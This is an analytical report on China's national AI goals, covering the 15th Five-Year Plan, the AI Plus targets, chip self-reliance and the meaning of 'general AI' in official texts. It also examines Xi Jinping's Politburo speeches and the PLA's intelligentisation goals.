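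The closest thing to an AI indicator is an anticipatory (non-binding) target to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. To reach it, these industries have to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster than the economy, or about 8 percent a year if GDP grows by 5 percent. That is a third of the growth rate that CAICT reported for the core AI industry in 2024.

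AI firms could help China meet this target, but China could also meet it without them, since the digital industries include telecommunications and cloud computing. Those industries could reach a 12.5 percent share with less growth if other industries stagnated. The goal is bounded, and American progress in AI could not undo it, but it is weak evidence of how far China wants to go with AI.

The plan's chapters on AI give no numbers for chips, computing power or models, though other parts of the plan set many numerical targets. By 2030, for example, China is to build 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G and have about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. The planners promised to "fully implement" AI Plus but did not repeat the 70 percent or 90 percent target.

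There are several possible reasons for the omission. Statisticians already measure nuclear capacity, but to measure AI use they would first have to agree on what an AI user is. The 2017 plan also showed how quickly a numerical target for AI can go out of date. And planners who wanted to stop cities from building too many data centres had good reason not to give them another target to pursue. Whatever the reason, the omission fits Arcesati's view of the percentages as signals.

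The only figure officials gave for the AI industry in 2030 was Zheng Shanjie's 10 trillion yuan for AI-related industries, which Xinhua reported six days before the legislature approved the plan. The plan does not include this figure. Since it is not in the table, it is neither binding nor anticipatory, and no agency is formally responsible for meeting it.

### Chips, computing power, models and rules

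The planners used strong language about chips but set no targets for their speed, the number China should make or the share of its demand they should meet. In chapter 8 they put integrated circuits first in a list of technologies that call for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs", and promised to develop "high-performance AI chips". In chapter 5 they also called for better manufacturing for the most advanced chips, high-performance processors and high-density memory. Paul Triolo wrote in the DigiChina forum that the plan is less about a single headline target for chips than about a whole domestic system of chips, software, data and applications.

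Self-reliance is a different kind of goal from usage or leadership. In principle, a country can complete it without being ahead of anyone. Once Chinese factories make every chip that Chinese data centres need, no foreign government can cut off the supply. In chapter 12, the planners called for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software, where "controllable" means free of dependence on foreign suppliers.

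The goal is harder to reach in practice because the chips that AI developers need improve every year, at a rate largely determined by Nvidia, the American market leader. A domestic supply that was good enough in 2026 may be inadequate by 2030. MIIT's target explicitly depends on foreign progress, since it is set at 90 percent of the computing power of advanced foreign chips. Arcesati expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even when American chips are available. When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to vetted Chinese customers, she writes, Xi was "not exactly jubilant". She also cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for chip companies.

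The section on computing power is more restrained. Planners called for "orderly development" of data centres and for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, but did not promise to build the clusters. The government would buy computing services and help small firms pay for them. Much of the effort goes into using existing machines better. Schaefer cites CAICT's estimate that only about 28 percent of Chinese computing runs on cloud services, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Many companies and agencies run their own small data centres and so compete for the same scarce chips. She suspects that planners turned to efficiency because the state can do little more to speed up progress in chipmaking.

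The planners listed areas of model research but set no performance levels to reach. They encouraged work on agents, robots, swarms of cooperating systems, and models that handle images and sound as well as text, along with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". They also called for a system to evaluate what models can do, which could one day provide the measurable levels that the plan lacks.

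Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argue in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that Chinese leaders are backing a range of approaches as a deliberate hedge, because American export controls have left the country short of computing power. They add that support for smaller, specialised models could help Chinese AI spread abroad. A government putting everything into reaching AGI first would probably concentrate its scarce chips on a few very large models.

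The rules for AI are in chapter 14, where planners promised better laws and ethical guidelines, stronger registration of algorithms and security assessments, a system for managing risk over the whole life of an AI product, and early warnings and emergency responses. These measures constrain AI development but set no level of risk or capability at which developers would have to stop. The State Council took the same approach in AI Plus, where it asked for monitoring of risks such as hallucinations and biased algorithms but set no point at which deployment should pause.

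### What changed after 2017

The table applies the four tests to the main goals in both documents, along with the manufacturing plan and Zheng's forecast.

| Goal | End date | Checkable level | Safe from a rival's progress | Stopping point or limit on means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus: usage rate over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | Yes | Only with a definition | Yes | Natural maximum of 100%, but no instruction to stop |
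| AI Plus: intelligent economy and society by 2035 | For arriving only | No | Yes | None |
| Manufacturing: 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use by 2027 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | None |
| Manufacturing: scale "among the highest in the world" by 2027 | For arriving only | Partly | No | None |
| Five-year plan: core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Five-year plan: "leading or co-leading" in more fields by 2030 | For arriving only | No | No | None |
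| Five-year plan: independent hardware and software for AI | No | No | Partly | None |
| Zheng's forecast: AI-related industries over 10 trillion yuan by 2030 | Yes | Only with a definition | Yes | None |

The relative goal in the five-year plan is milder than those of 2017. It covers science and technology as a whole, not AI in particular, and China could meet it by catching up with the leaders in a few more fields. Countries can also share a "co-leading" position, unlike the "commanding heights" of the 2017 plan. But the planners kept some of the older language, writing elsewhere of seeking "a dominant position of technological development" and, in chapter 13, of a need to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". In 2017 the State Council sought the commanding heights of AI technology itself, so the competition has partly moved from inventing AI to using it.

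The larger change is that the State Council now sets a target for how many people or firms should use AI. It had no such target in 2017, but by 2025 this was the only number in its main AI programme. The target suits China because its firms have a huge domestic market and strong open models but are short of the best chips, so wide use is easier to achieve than a clear lead in capability. It also suits a government that expects AI to make up for slower growth and an ageing population.

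Self-reliance has also become more important. Triolo notes that officials wrote the 2021 plan before the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports, and that they treated semiconductors as part of ordinary modernisation. Later planners wrote about bottlenecks and resilience. American policy thus helped to shape Chinese goals, including those that do not involve overtaking the United States.

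The new targets add to the old ones. The commission's staff list the 2017 plan among the earlier policies that the five-year plan builds on, and neither the State Council nor the legislature has withdrawn the goal of world-leading AI by 2030. The 90 percent usage rate and the digital industries' 12.5 percent share of GDP are also targets for 2030. Of the three documents, only AI Plus sets an AI goal for a later date, an intelligent economy and society by 2035, and that goal includes neither a number nor a world ranking.

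## What Chinese official texts mean by general AI

Chinese officials have set dates for usage rates, industry revenue and world leadership in AI, but none of the main central documents sets a date for AGI. Some of them contain the phrase that English speakers often translate as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese for "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "general", "universal" or "all-purpose", and Chinese engineers use it for many things that bear no resemblance to a human mind. The official Chinese text of the National People's Congress's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) uses it for satellite computers, electronic components and quantum computers, and in the case of quantum computers pairs it with its opposite, *zhuanyong* (专用), "special-purpose".

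The phrase can therefore mean AI that matches people at most mental tasks, or AI that can do many different jobs, as any chatbot can. Nobody had built the first kind in 2017, whereas a government that wants the second kind today is asking for better versions of products already on sale. The central texts that use the phrase don't define it, so readers have to infer its meaning from context and from what officials funded under that name.

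### From a research topic to the Politburo

The State Council's 2017 plan lists "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论) among its research topics. Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), an essay in his newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, calls this a passing mention. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article in the Washington think tank Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*, treats it as the start of a long pursuit. It also cites the State Council's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力) as evidence. But engineers say a system generalises when it works on examples it did not meet in training, so even a system that can only recognise faces can generalise well.

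The phrase reached the top of the party in late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The published summary of the Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy included one sentence on AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. Officials were to attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. The sentence gives no budget, project or date, and it uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视, "attach importance to"), for both development and risk.

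English translations of the term differed from the start. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI", which it described as a more powerful version of current AI. Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for the research institute GovAI, used "general artificial intelligence" and noted that "AGI" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" are also possible, depending on context. It cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, in which general AI has universality, autonomy, creativity and the capacity to learn. A chatbot would not need all of these qualities, but the definition doesn't compare AI with people or include anything measurable.

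A couple of months later, the *People's Daily* published an article whose title, 重视通用人工智能发展, repeated the Politburo's words. It contrasted specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks, with general AI, which can take in text, images and speech and apply what it has learned to new problems. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who relies heavily on this article. The Skeptic argues that party media often clarify a new policy phrase after a major meeting, and that here they explained the phrase as meaning AI that can do several tasks.

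The Skeptic leaves out an awkward clause. In the Chinese text, which Chan quotes, general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences "like a person" (像人一样). Researchers usually reserve the label "strong AI" for machines with human-like general intelligence. But the article compares the system to people in how it transfers knowledge, and does not claim that it would match people at most tasks, let alone surpass them. The article is also weak evidence of what the Politburo meant, because ChinaTalk describes it as an op-ed, which ranks below the paper's editorials and unsigned commentaries.

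Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the same newspaper in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. If strong AI and general AI are the same thing, he was describing general AI as a stage that the technology enters gradually, without a clear threshold.

### What cities and ministries paid for

The city of Beijing acted within weeks of the Politburo meeting. In May 2023 its government issued *Several Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of General AI* (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施), along with a plan for partnerships between companies and public bodies. Most of the support was for large language models. Heide's summary includes:

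- subsidised computing from a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, with extra capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei
- a data partnership with nine founding members, and a platform on which volunteers or paid workers could label data
- research on reasoning, on agents and on alternatives to the prevailing methods
- tests of models by independent non-profit bodies, and research on making AI follow human intentions.

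Chan finds that such documents differ little from policies for ordinary AI, and thinks local officials use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably. He seems right about the computing and data measures. But Jamestown points to another passage, in which the city promised to "explore new paths" for general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through robots that learn by acting in the world and systems modelled on the brain. This suggests that officials did not equate general AI with language models. The city seems to have used "general AI" both for the models it already had and for something that might come after them.

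Other local governments leaned toward the everyday sense of "general AI". In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General AI Innovation Application Competition", which drew more than 120 companies. Anhui province co-hosted a similar contest with over 300 teams and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. A contest in *applying* general AI makes sense only if general AI already exists. Anhui also had a general AI plan for 2023 to 2025, but the subsidies look like an ordinary attempt to attract business.

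The industry ministry (MIIT) was more specific. Its September 2023 call for projects, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), named four priorities: the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. The ministry published tasks, and companies or research bodies applied to take them on, alone or in groups of up to five. Ren Aiguang, a ministry official, said ten days later that there was no time to lose in seizing an advantage in future industries, including the metaverse as well as general AI, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported.

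The ministry's task list set targets for chips and data centres under the heading of general AI. By 2025 a training chip should perform over 500 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, about four times the ministry's target for 2020. A computing cluster should have at least 1,024 AI chips and a total capacity of over 500 petaflops (500 quadrillion calculations a second), which 1,024 chips at the target speed would provide.

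ChinaTalk's Skeptic calls 1,024 chips a rounding error beside American clusters and takes this as a sign that the ministry wasn't serious about AGI. The number is a minimum (不低于, "no lower than"), so it does not show how large a cluster the ministry would have liked. Still, a ministry that expected human-level AI to come from enormous computing power would hardly have set the minimum so low. The ministry also asked for a large Chinese-language text collection and for clusters that could resume training a model within minutes of a fault, both of which anyone training a large language model needs.

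### Two projects in Wuhan

Both meanings of the phrase apply in Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. In May 2021, two years before the Politburo's sentence, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced the Wuhan General AI Platform (武汉通用人工智能平台). *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes the immediate purpose as bringing AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. A new computing centre hosts the project's main model, Zidong Taichu, which handles text, images and other kinds of data. By September 2024 the centre was reportedly serving 300 companies.

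The partners promised *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) general AI, which Hannas and colleagues translate as "autonomously controllable AGI". In Chinese technology policy, *zizhu kekong* usually means free of dependence on foreign suppliers, as it does in the five-year plan's passage on hardware and software. An English reader may instead take the translation as a promise to keep a powerful system under human control. "Home-grown general-purpose AI" would be closer to what the platform offered Wuhan's companies.

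The other project is more ambitious. In November 2022 Peking University set up an AI institute in the same zone, with the computer scientist Zhu Songchun as chief scientist. Its staff are building a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), a virtual society of millions of simulated people in which officials could test policies and monitor things like population movements. Zhu holds that genuine AGI has to learn by acting in an environment. Hannas and colleagues describe the simulator as both a tool of social control and a route to AGI, and they think its developers expect it to grow more intelligent as it takes in data about the city.

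Zhu had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with support from the city and the science and education ministries. According to Jamestown, the institute was meant to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In 2023 it set up a national key laboratory with Peking University that has general AI in its name, according to a profile of Zhu on the World Robot Conference's website. In 2024 his team released Tong Tong (通通), a simulated little girl it called the world's first "general intelligent agent", and the Beijing government included her in its annual work report. In this work, "general AI" clearly means human-like intelligence. There is no agreed test for it, however, which makes it easy for a team to claim a "first".

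The central government also funds this kind of research. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic science, published a guide for general AI projects that covers human-like learning and simulated environments. Hannas and colleagues say that the guide confirms state backing for the Wuhan simulator. The passage they quote describes the same kind of work but doesn't mention Wuhan or the simulator, so it confirms backing for the field but not for that project.

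### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

The consultancy Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the March 2026 draft of the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is true only if one discounts the 2017 reference to mathematical models, but AGI had still moved from a research topic into the country's highest plan.

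The planners gave general AI one short phrase in the National People's Congress text, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths for the development of general artificial intelligence". One English version, "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", is stronger because it adds "actively" and "towards". The Chinese wording could mean that general AI is a goal or that it is already under way.

In two earlier official uses of the same wording, a "path" is a technical approach. Beijing's officials wrote in 2023 of exploring "new paths" and had robots and brain-inspired systems in mind. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, called for exploring the development of general AI through "multiple paths" (多路径), according to a Chinese press report that Hannas and colleagues cite. The planners' half-sentence also comes right after a list of approaches such as agents and robots.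 It most likely means that researchers should keep trying several routes to a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

The plan's next sentence supports the same reading, calling for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to develop in step. The planners thus had a separate term for the all-purpose models already in use, and they didn't ask anyone to explore paths to those. This makes "general-purpose AI" a weak translation of the half-sentence, though it suits many of the local documents. Still, the planners may have meant only something more flexible than the models of 2026, not AI equal to people at most tasks.

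The plan's list of frontier research contains a second mention of general AI, which has attracted less attention. Under brain science, after treatments for brain disease, the planners promised to "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems" (构建类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a stronger commitment than "explore". The AI entry in the same list covers chips, model design, explainable algorithms and safety technology, but not general AI. A government organising a national drive for AGI would be unlikely to put its firmest promise among the neuroscience projects.

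### Is AGI a goal of the Chinese state?

Hannas and colleagues write that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and that the Chinese government shares this goal with companies and institutes. In a note to that sentence, they cite DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET study of research institutions, neither of which is a central policy document. Their best evidence is state funding, which shows that the government welcomes AGI research but leaves unclear how high a priority it is.

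The Chinese text of AI Plus does not support Jamestown's account, which traces a line from the 2017 plan through the local programmes to AI Plus and says the programme "codified AGI-linked targets". The State Council's dated goals concern the use of devices and agents, economic growth and public administration, and Chan finds no direct reference to AGI anywhere in the programme. Jamestown cites the "AI-native enterprise" (智能原生企业), which it describes as rooted in general intelligence, but the Chinese words mean only a business built around AI. It also cites a June 2025 meeting at which MIIT told its staff to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models". Here "general" means all-purpose as opposed to specialised, the same distinction the five-year planners later drew.

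Jamestown also reads the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI as a tacit endorsement of AGI, because Xi spoke of gaining the upper hand. But the headline of the official summary stresses applications (突出应用导向), and Chan notes that Xi did not mention AGI. Jamestown quotes the head of Alibaba as evidence that the party now sees AGI as attainable, but he does not speak for the party.

Jamestown's argument about strategy is more persuasive. Officials who want AI in every factory may also want AGI, since wide use brings in money and data while frontier research reduces dependence on foreigners. Enthusiasm for applications is therefore poor evidence of indifference to AGI. But Jamestown also predicted that its reading would soon show up as more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The 2026 manufacturing plan does set a numerical target for agents,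 but the five-year plan, where a national AGI drive would most naturally appear, sets none for computing power or capability.

Those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI have the stronger case. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China, a business magazine, in September 2025 that China's top leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. They also wrote that most influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step toward AGI. ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic in its own debate, having found no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon.

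ChinaTalk's test was demanding, however. It asked whether officials believe that systems better than people at essentially every mental task will probably arrive within years. A government could think AGI worth pursuing for two decades and still fail that test. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke discuss neither the Politburo's 2023 sentence nor Zhu's institute, and they wrote before the five-year plan appeared. Since March 2026 it has been harder to say that AGI has no place among national priorities, although it is still not a target.

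Chan addresses both the Politburo's sentence and the institute, and accepts that the institute is explicitly pursuing AGI. He thinks national leaders see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which countries compete to use well. "Nobody 'won' the internet," he writes. He also argues that Chinese discussions lack the American assumption that whoever gets to AGI first wins everything. For this he mostly cites people in industry and research, such as Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once others have proved it. Their statements are no better as evidence of the state's view than those of Alibaba's chief, whom Jamestown cites.

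Chan considers whether Beijing could be hiding a crash programme, and answers that officials use the phrase "general AI" openly and let company founders talk freely about AGI. This makes it unlikely that Beijing is trying to conceal an interest in AGI, but it is weak evidence of whether a secret project exists. Spending and chip allocation are better evidence of that.

The Chinese state supports AGI research through bodies ranging from local institutes to the national science foundation, and the five-year plan now encourages it. But no central text obliges anyone to reach AGI, whereas provincial governors have obligations on forest cover. Jamestown and CSET are wrong to treat support for research as a national race to meet a deadline, and the sceptics go too far if they conclude that officials only ever mean chatbots by "general AI".

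### Founders speak more plainly

Company founders' statements are much less ambiguous. "Our destination is AGI," Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview, using the English abbreviation. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu said that his company was researching superintelligence and how to keep it aligned with human aims. But Robin Li of Baidu has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it.

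Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has been the most explicit about AGI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk reports, he called it his company's ultimate goal and said it would be able to do over 80 percent of what humans can. That autumn he described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. He said it was only a starting point, and that AI would go on to become superintelligence (超级人工智能) that surpasses people and improves itself.

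Wu describes AGI as a rough level of capability, so an outsider could argue about whether Alibaba had reached it, while the officials' phrase specifies no level. In the terms used for state goals, AGI is a threshold for Wu on the way to an open-ended goal, a system that keeps improving itself.

Meetings between founders and leaders did not change the official language much. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, shortly before Li's annual report to the legislature. According to ChinaTalk, Li used the report to promise AI Plus, wide application of large models, and phones and computers with AI built in. ChinaTalk concludes that if Liang had hoped to interest the premier in AGI, he did not succeed.

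None of the central documents discussed here adopts superintelligence as a goal. The term does not appear in the AI chapters of the five-year plan, and the State Council's AI Plus goals with target dates include nothing similar. Jamestown's evidence for such a goal is Wu's speech.

### A goal with no finish and no limit

The table sets out what officials committed themselves to under the name of general AI.

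| Text | Commitment | End date | Checkable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2017 | Research on mathematical models and theories | None | No |
| Politburo, April 2023 | "Attach importance to" its development | None | No |
| Beijing city, May 2023 | "Explore new paths" | None of its own; the city's wider AI plan ran to 2025 | No |
| MIIT, September 2023 | Faster chips, clusters of at least 1,024 AI chips | 2025 | Yes |
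| Five-year plan, 2026 | "Explore" development paths | 2030, when the plan ends | No |
| Five-year plan, 2026 | "Build" brain-inspired systems | 2030, when the plan ends | No |

Only MIIT's targets are bounded, and they apply to equipment. A company could meet all of them without making measurable progress toward AGI, and it could still meet them after an American breakthrough.

A government can "explore paths" with almost any level of effort, unlike most open-ended goals, which push it to do more. A planner could report progress after funding three small laboratories or thirty large ones. The goal also involves no comparison with other countries, so Chinese officials would not have missed a target if an American company announced AGI tomorrow. The pressure to respond would come from the older goal of world-leading AI by 2030, for which the announcement would be a serious setback.

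The wording also gives no reassurance to anyone who fears a race. It sets no limit on the capabilities China would develop, and it makes no one responsible for deciding whether a path is too dangerous to follow. The next plan could replace "explore" with "achieve by 2035" without contradicting this one.

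## Xi Jinping's speeches, military goals and the language of competition

Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo call for speed, which the five-year plan's half-sentence on general AI does not, and they are the strongest evidence that China's AI goals are open-ended. The Politburo has devoted two of its regular study sessions to AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. At these sessions an expert gives a lecture and Xi then makes a speech. According to ChinaTalk, lecturers can have up to three dress rehearsals, and the sessions serve more to broadcast the leader's settled views than to work out new policy. Xinhua publishes a summary afterwards, known as a readout, so most of the wording attributed to Xi is an officially approved paraphrase.

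### Two sessions on AI

At a 2018 session, Xi called faster development of AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology competition, according to DigiChina's translation of the readout, *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He wanted China to be among the leaders in AI theory and to occupy "the high ground" in core technologies. The State Council had used much the same language in its 2017 plan, and ChinaTalk supposes that the session was meant to clarify how officials should carry out that plan.

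The Chinese word for initiative, *zhudongquan* (主动权), suggests being free to choose one's next move instead of reacting to someone else's. A country can want that without wanting to be first. Xi also gave the word a defensive meaning when he said that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands". But the initiative in a competition still depends on a country's position relative to its rivals, so no country can secure it permanently.

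In 2025 Xi used the phrase *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi* (占领先机、赢得优势). CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates this as "seize this critical moment and win superiority", while Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, has "seize the initiative and gain the advantage". Sinocism's milder version is probably better, because *youshi* also appears in the readout's first paragraph, where Xi speaks of the strengths of China's system for mobilising national resources, and CSET translates it there as "advantages". But *xianji* means the opening that goes to whoever moves first, so the phrase is competitive in any translation.

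Xi said that China had to achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools if it was to win the advantage. He took it for granted that China wanted the advantage, rather than presenting it as a target, and gave no date or measure for it.

The word "competition" does not appear in CSET's translation of the 2025 readout. Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", acknowledging that China was behind in some areas, and named high-end chips and basic software as the technologies to master. By then the United States had been restricting chip exports to China for more than two years.

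Applications were prominent on both occasions. In 2018 Xi listed many uses, including schools, hospitals, elderly care, smart cities and public security. He gave fewer examples in 2025, but ChinaTalk interprets the headline's stress on applications as a greater emphasis on spreading existing technology.

Xi's language on risk changed more. His 2018 remarks included a short passage near the end on analysing and preventing potential risks. The 2025 readout had a whole paragraph on risks, which he called "unprecedented", and he asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Four months later the State Council asked for the same three things in AI Plus. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, point out that Xi named no particular technology or danger.

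Contributors to DigiChina's forum *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* disagreed about what Xi wanted. Kristy Loke concluded that China believes it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI, without racing to AGI. Paul Triolo thought that Chinese leaders saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and summed up their position as "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of CSET was struck mainly by how little the message had changed since 2018, and by its failure to mention large language models and other recent advances.

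Loke and Triolo are partly answering different questions. The emphasis on applications supports Loke's account of how China means to compete, and the passage on chips supports Triolo's account of what it fears. "Supremacy" goes further than the readout, though, because a country that worries about being cut off from chips may only want to be safe from its rivals. Neither analyst identifies a point at which Xi would consider the competition won. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation says outright that the 2018 speech set no such point. In his view, it treated AI as a frontier with "open-ended, system-shaping implications".

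### What leaders tell foreigners

Three months before the 2025 session, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had sounded quite different. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and leads the party's commission on science and technology. After addressing the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he was asked how AI could benefit humanity. He answered that China would not "blindly follow others' practices or engage in excessive international competition", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, uses "unrestrained" instead of "excessive" in its translation.

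Ding said that China was developing AI mainly to change its economy, modernise the country and improve the lives of its people. He compared regulation to a car's brakes, without which no driver would dare to accelerate. He also warned that "disorderly competition" between countries was an obvious danger that people were ignoring, and he wanted the United Nations to play the central role in writing rules.

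In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the sceptic quotes Ding's remark as proof that China has no "race mentality", and the believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to calm Americans. The remark is less conclusive than either of them assumes, because Ding ruled out only excessive competition and China decides what counts as excessive.

In July 2026, Xi told foreign attendees at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for open source, shared rules and AI that stays under human control. He also objected to governments that overstretch the idea of national security, a common Chinese complaint about American export controls. When describing China's own progress, he mentioned an industry worth at least 1 trillion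 yuan and smart devices in countless homes, but not the goal of leading the world by 2030.

He also promised that, over five years, China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. These goals are bounded and easy to check, but they don't limit the AI China will build.

### Audience, speaker or policy

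In Shanghai, Xi took a line similar to Ding's while speaking from a prepared text, so Ding's lesser authority and possible improvisation explain little of the difference between the two men's statements.

Policy could also have changed between January and April 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same week Ding spoke, and the attention it drew may have made Chinese leaders more ambitious. But Xi had already talked in 2018 of winning the initiative, and state media still quote him on it.

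Audience explains more, as two speeches Xi gave within nine days in July 2026 show most clearly. On 8 July he told a large gathering of Chinese scientists that scientific and technological strength was increasingly the core of a country's competitiveness, and that China was turning from a participant in world science into a pioneer and leader, according to Xinhua's text of the speech. He presented the rise of AI as a reason to hurry towards self-reliance and the goal of becoming a "science and technology power" by 2035. He noted with approval that research spending had reached 2.8 percent of GDP in 2025, passing the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time.

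On 14 July, a Xinhua article for Chinese readers previewed the Shanghai conference by repeating Xi's 2018 line about winning the initiative in global competition. State television opened a report with the same line that day and interviewed Gao Wen, who had given the 2018 lecture. Gao praised Xi for showing China how to seize the commanding heights of the intelligent age. When Xi spoke in Shanghai three days later, he used the image of a symphony.

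Domestic and foreign audiences hear about both competition and cooperation, but in different proportions. Foreign scientists attended the speech on 8 July, the Xinhua article went on to discuss global cooperation, and the Politburo heard in 2025 that AI could be an "international public good". In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an English article in the *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) write that China has kept the initiative in AI "in its own hands" through its work on chips.

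China's calls for cooperation can also be reconciled with its efforts to compete. A country in second place has good reason to oppose the leader's dominance while trying to overtake it, and US documents that openly call for dominance make that objection more persuasive. Offering to cooperate can also be a way to compete. ChinaTalk suspects that Xi's talk of AI as a public good is largely about getting other countries to adopt Chinese AI and accept rules that suit China, since he also told the Politburo to grasp the initiative in AI governance.

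Ding's remark may also have reflected domestic concerns. On 8 July Xi warned China's regions against blindly chasing trends and against "involution-style" competition, in which rivals exhaust themselves for little gain. Ding used similar language about competition between countries. Ding may really have disliked waste, which would discourage a spending race with American labs, but China could still try to lead at a lower cost.

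When the messages conflict, the domestic version is the better guide to what officials will do, because it instructs them. For example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 Politburo study session in its 2021 blockchain policy. Nobody in the Chinese government is responsible for keeping competition from becoming excessive.

### Military goals

In his report to the party congress of October 2017, Xi said that the modernisation of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should be basically complete by 2035 and that they should be "world-class" by the middle of the century. The party later added a goal for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding.

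On 30 July 2026 Xi held another Politburo study session, on the military, where he told members to meet the 2027 goal and make "decisive progress" towards the one for 2035, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese report places both tasks in the 15th Five-Year Plan period, which ends in 2030. Xi also called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual construction of an "intelligent military system".

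Chinese strategists describe military modernisation as three overlapping processes: mechanisation, which brought engines and armour; informatisation, which brought sensors and networks; and *zhinenghua* (智能化), usually translated as "intelligentisation", which brings AI into weapons, intelligence and command. Xinhua's *PLA celebrates 99th founding anniversary in march toward world-class military* (2026) reports that the PLA is pursuing all three together. Nishanth (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, written for the defence publisher Janes, finds that the five-year plan prioritises this transition, emphasising AI, autonomous systems and networks. Liang (2026), in *PLA to mark 99th anniversary with equipment leap, combat readiness*, describes a PLA publicity series, released for Army Day that year, that shows packs of robotic wolves storming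 a beach with rocket launchers.

Under the four tests, the military goals look much like "world-leading AI by 2030". They have deadlines, but no published measure of success and no stopping point.

| Goal | End date | Checkable level | Safe from a rival's progress | Stopping point or limit on means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, 2018: the initiative in global technological competition | No | No | No | Limit on means (AI must be controllable) |
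| Xi, 2025: "win the advantage" in AI | No | No | No | Limit on means (AI must be controllable) |
| Science and technology power by 2035 | For arriving only | No | No | None |
| PLA centenary goal, 2027 | For arriving only | Not from published texts | Partly | Limit on means (party command) |
| Armed forces basically modernised by 2035 | For arriving only | No | Partly | Limit on means (party command) |
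| "World-class" armed forces by mid-century | For arriving only | No | No | Limit on means (party command) |
| "Intelligent military system" | No | No | Partly | Limit on means (party command) |

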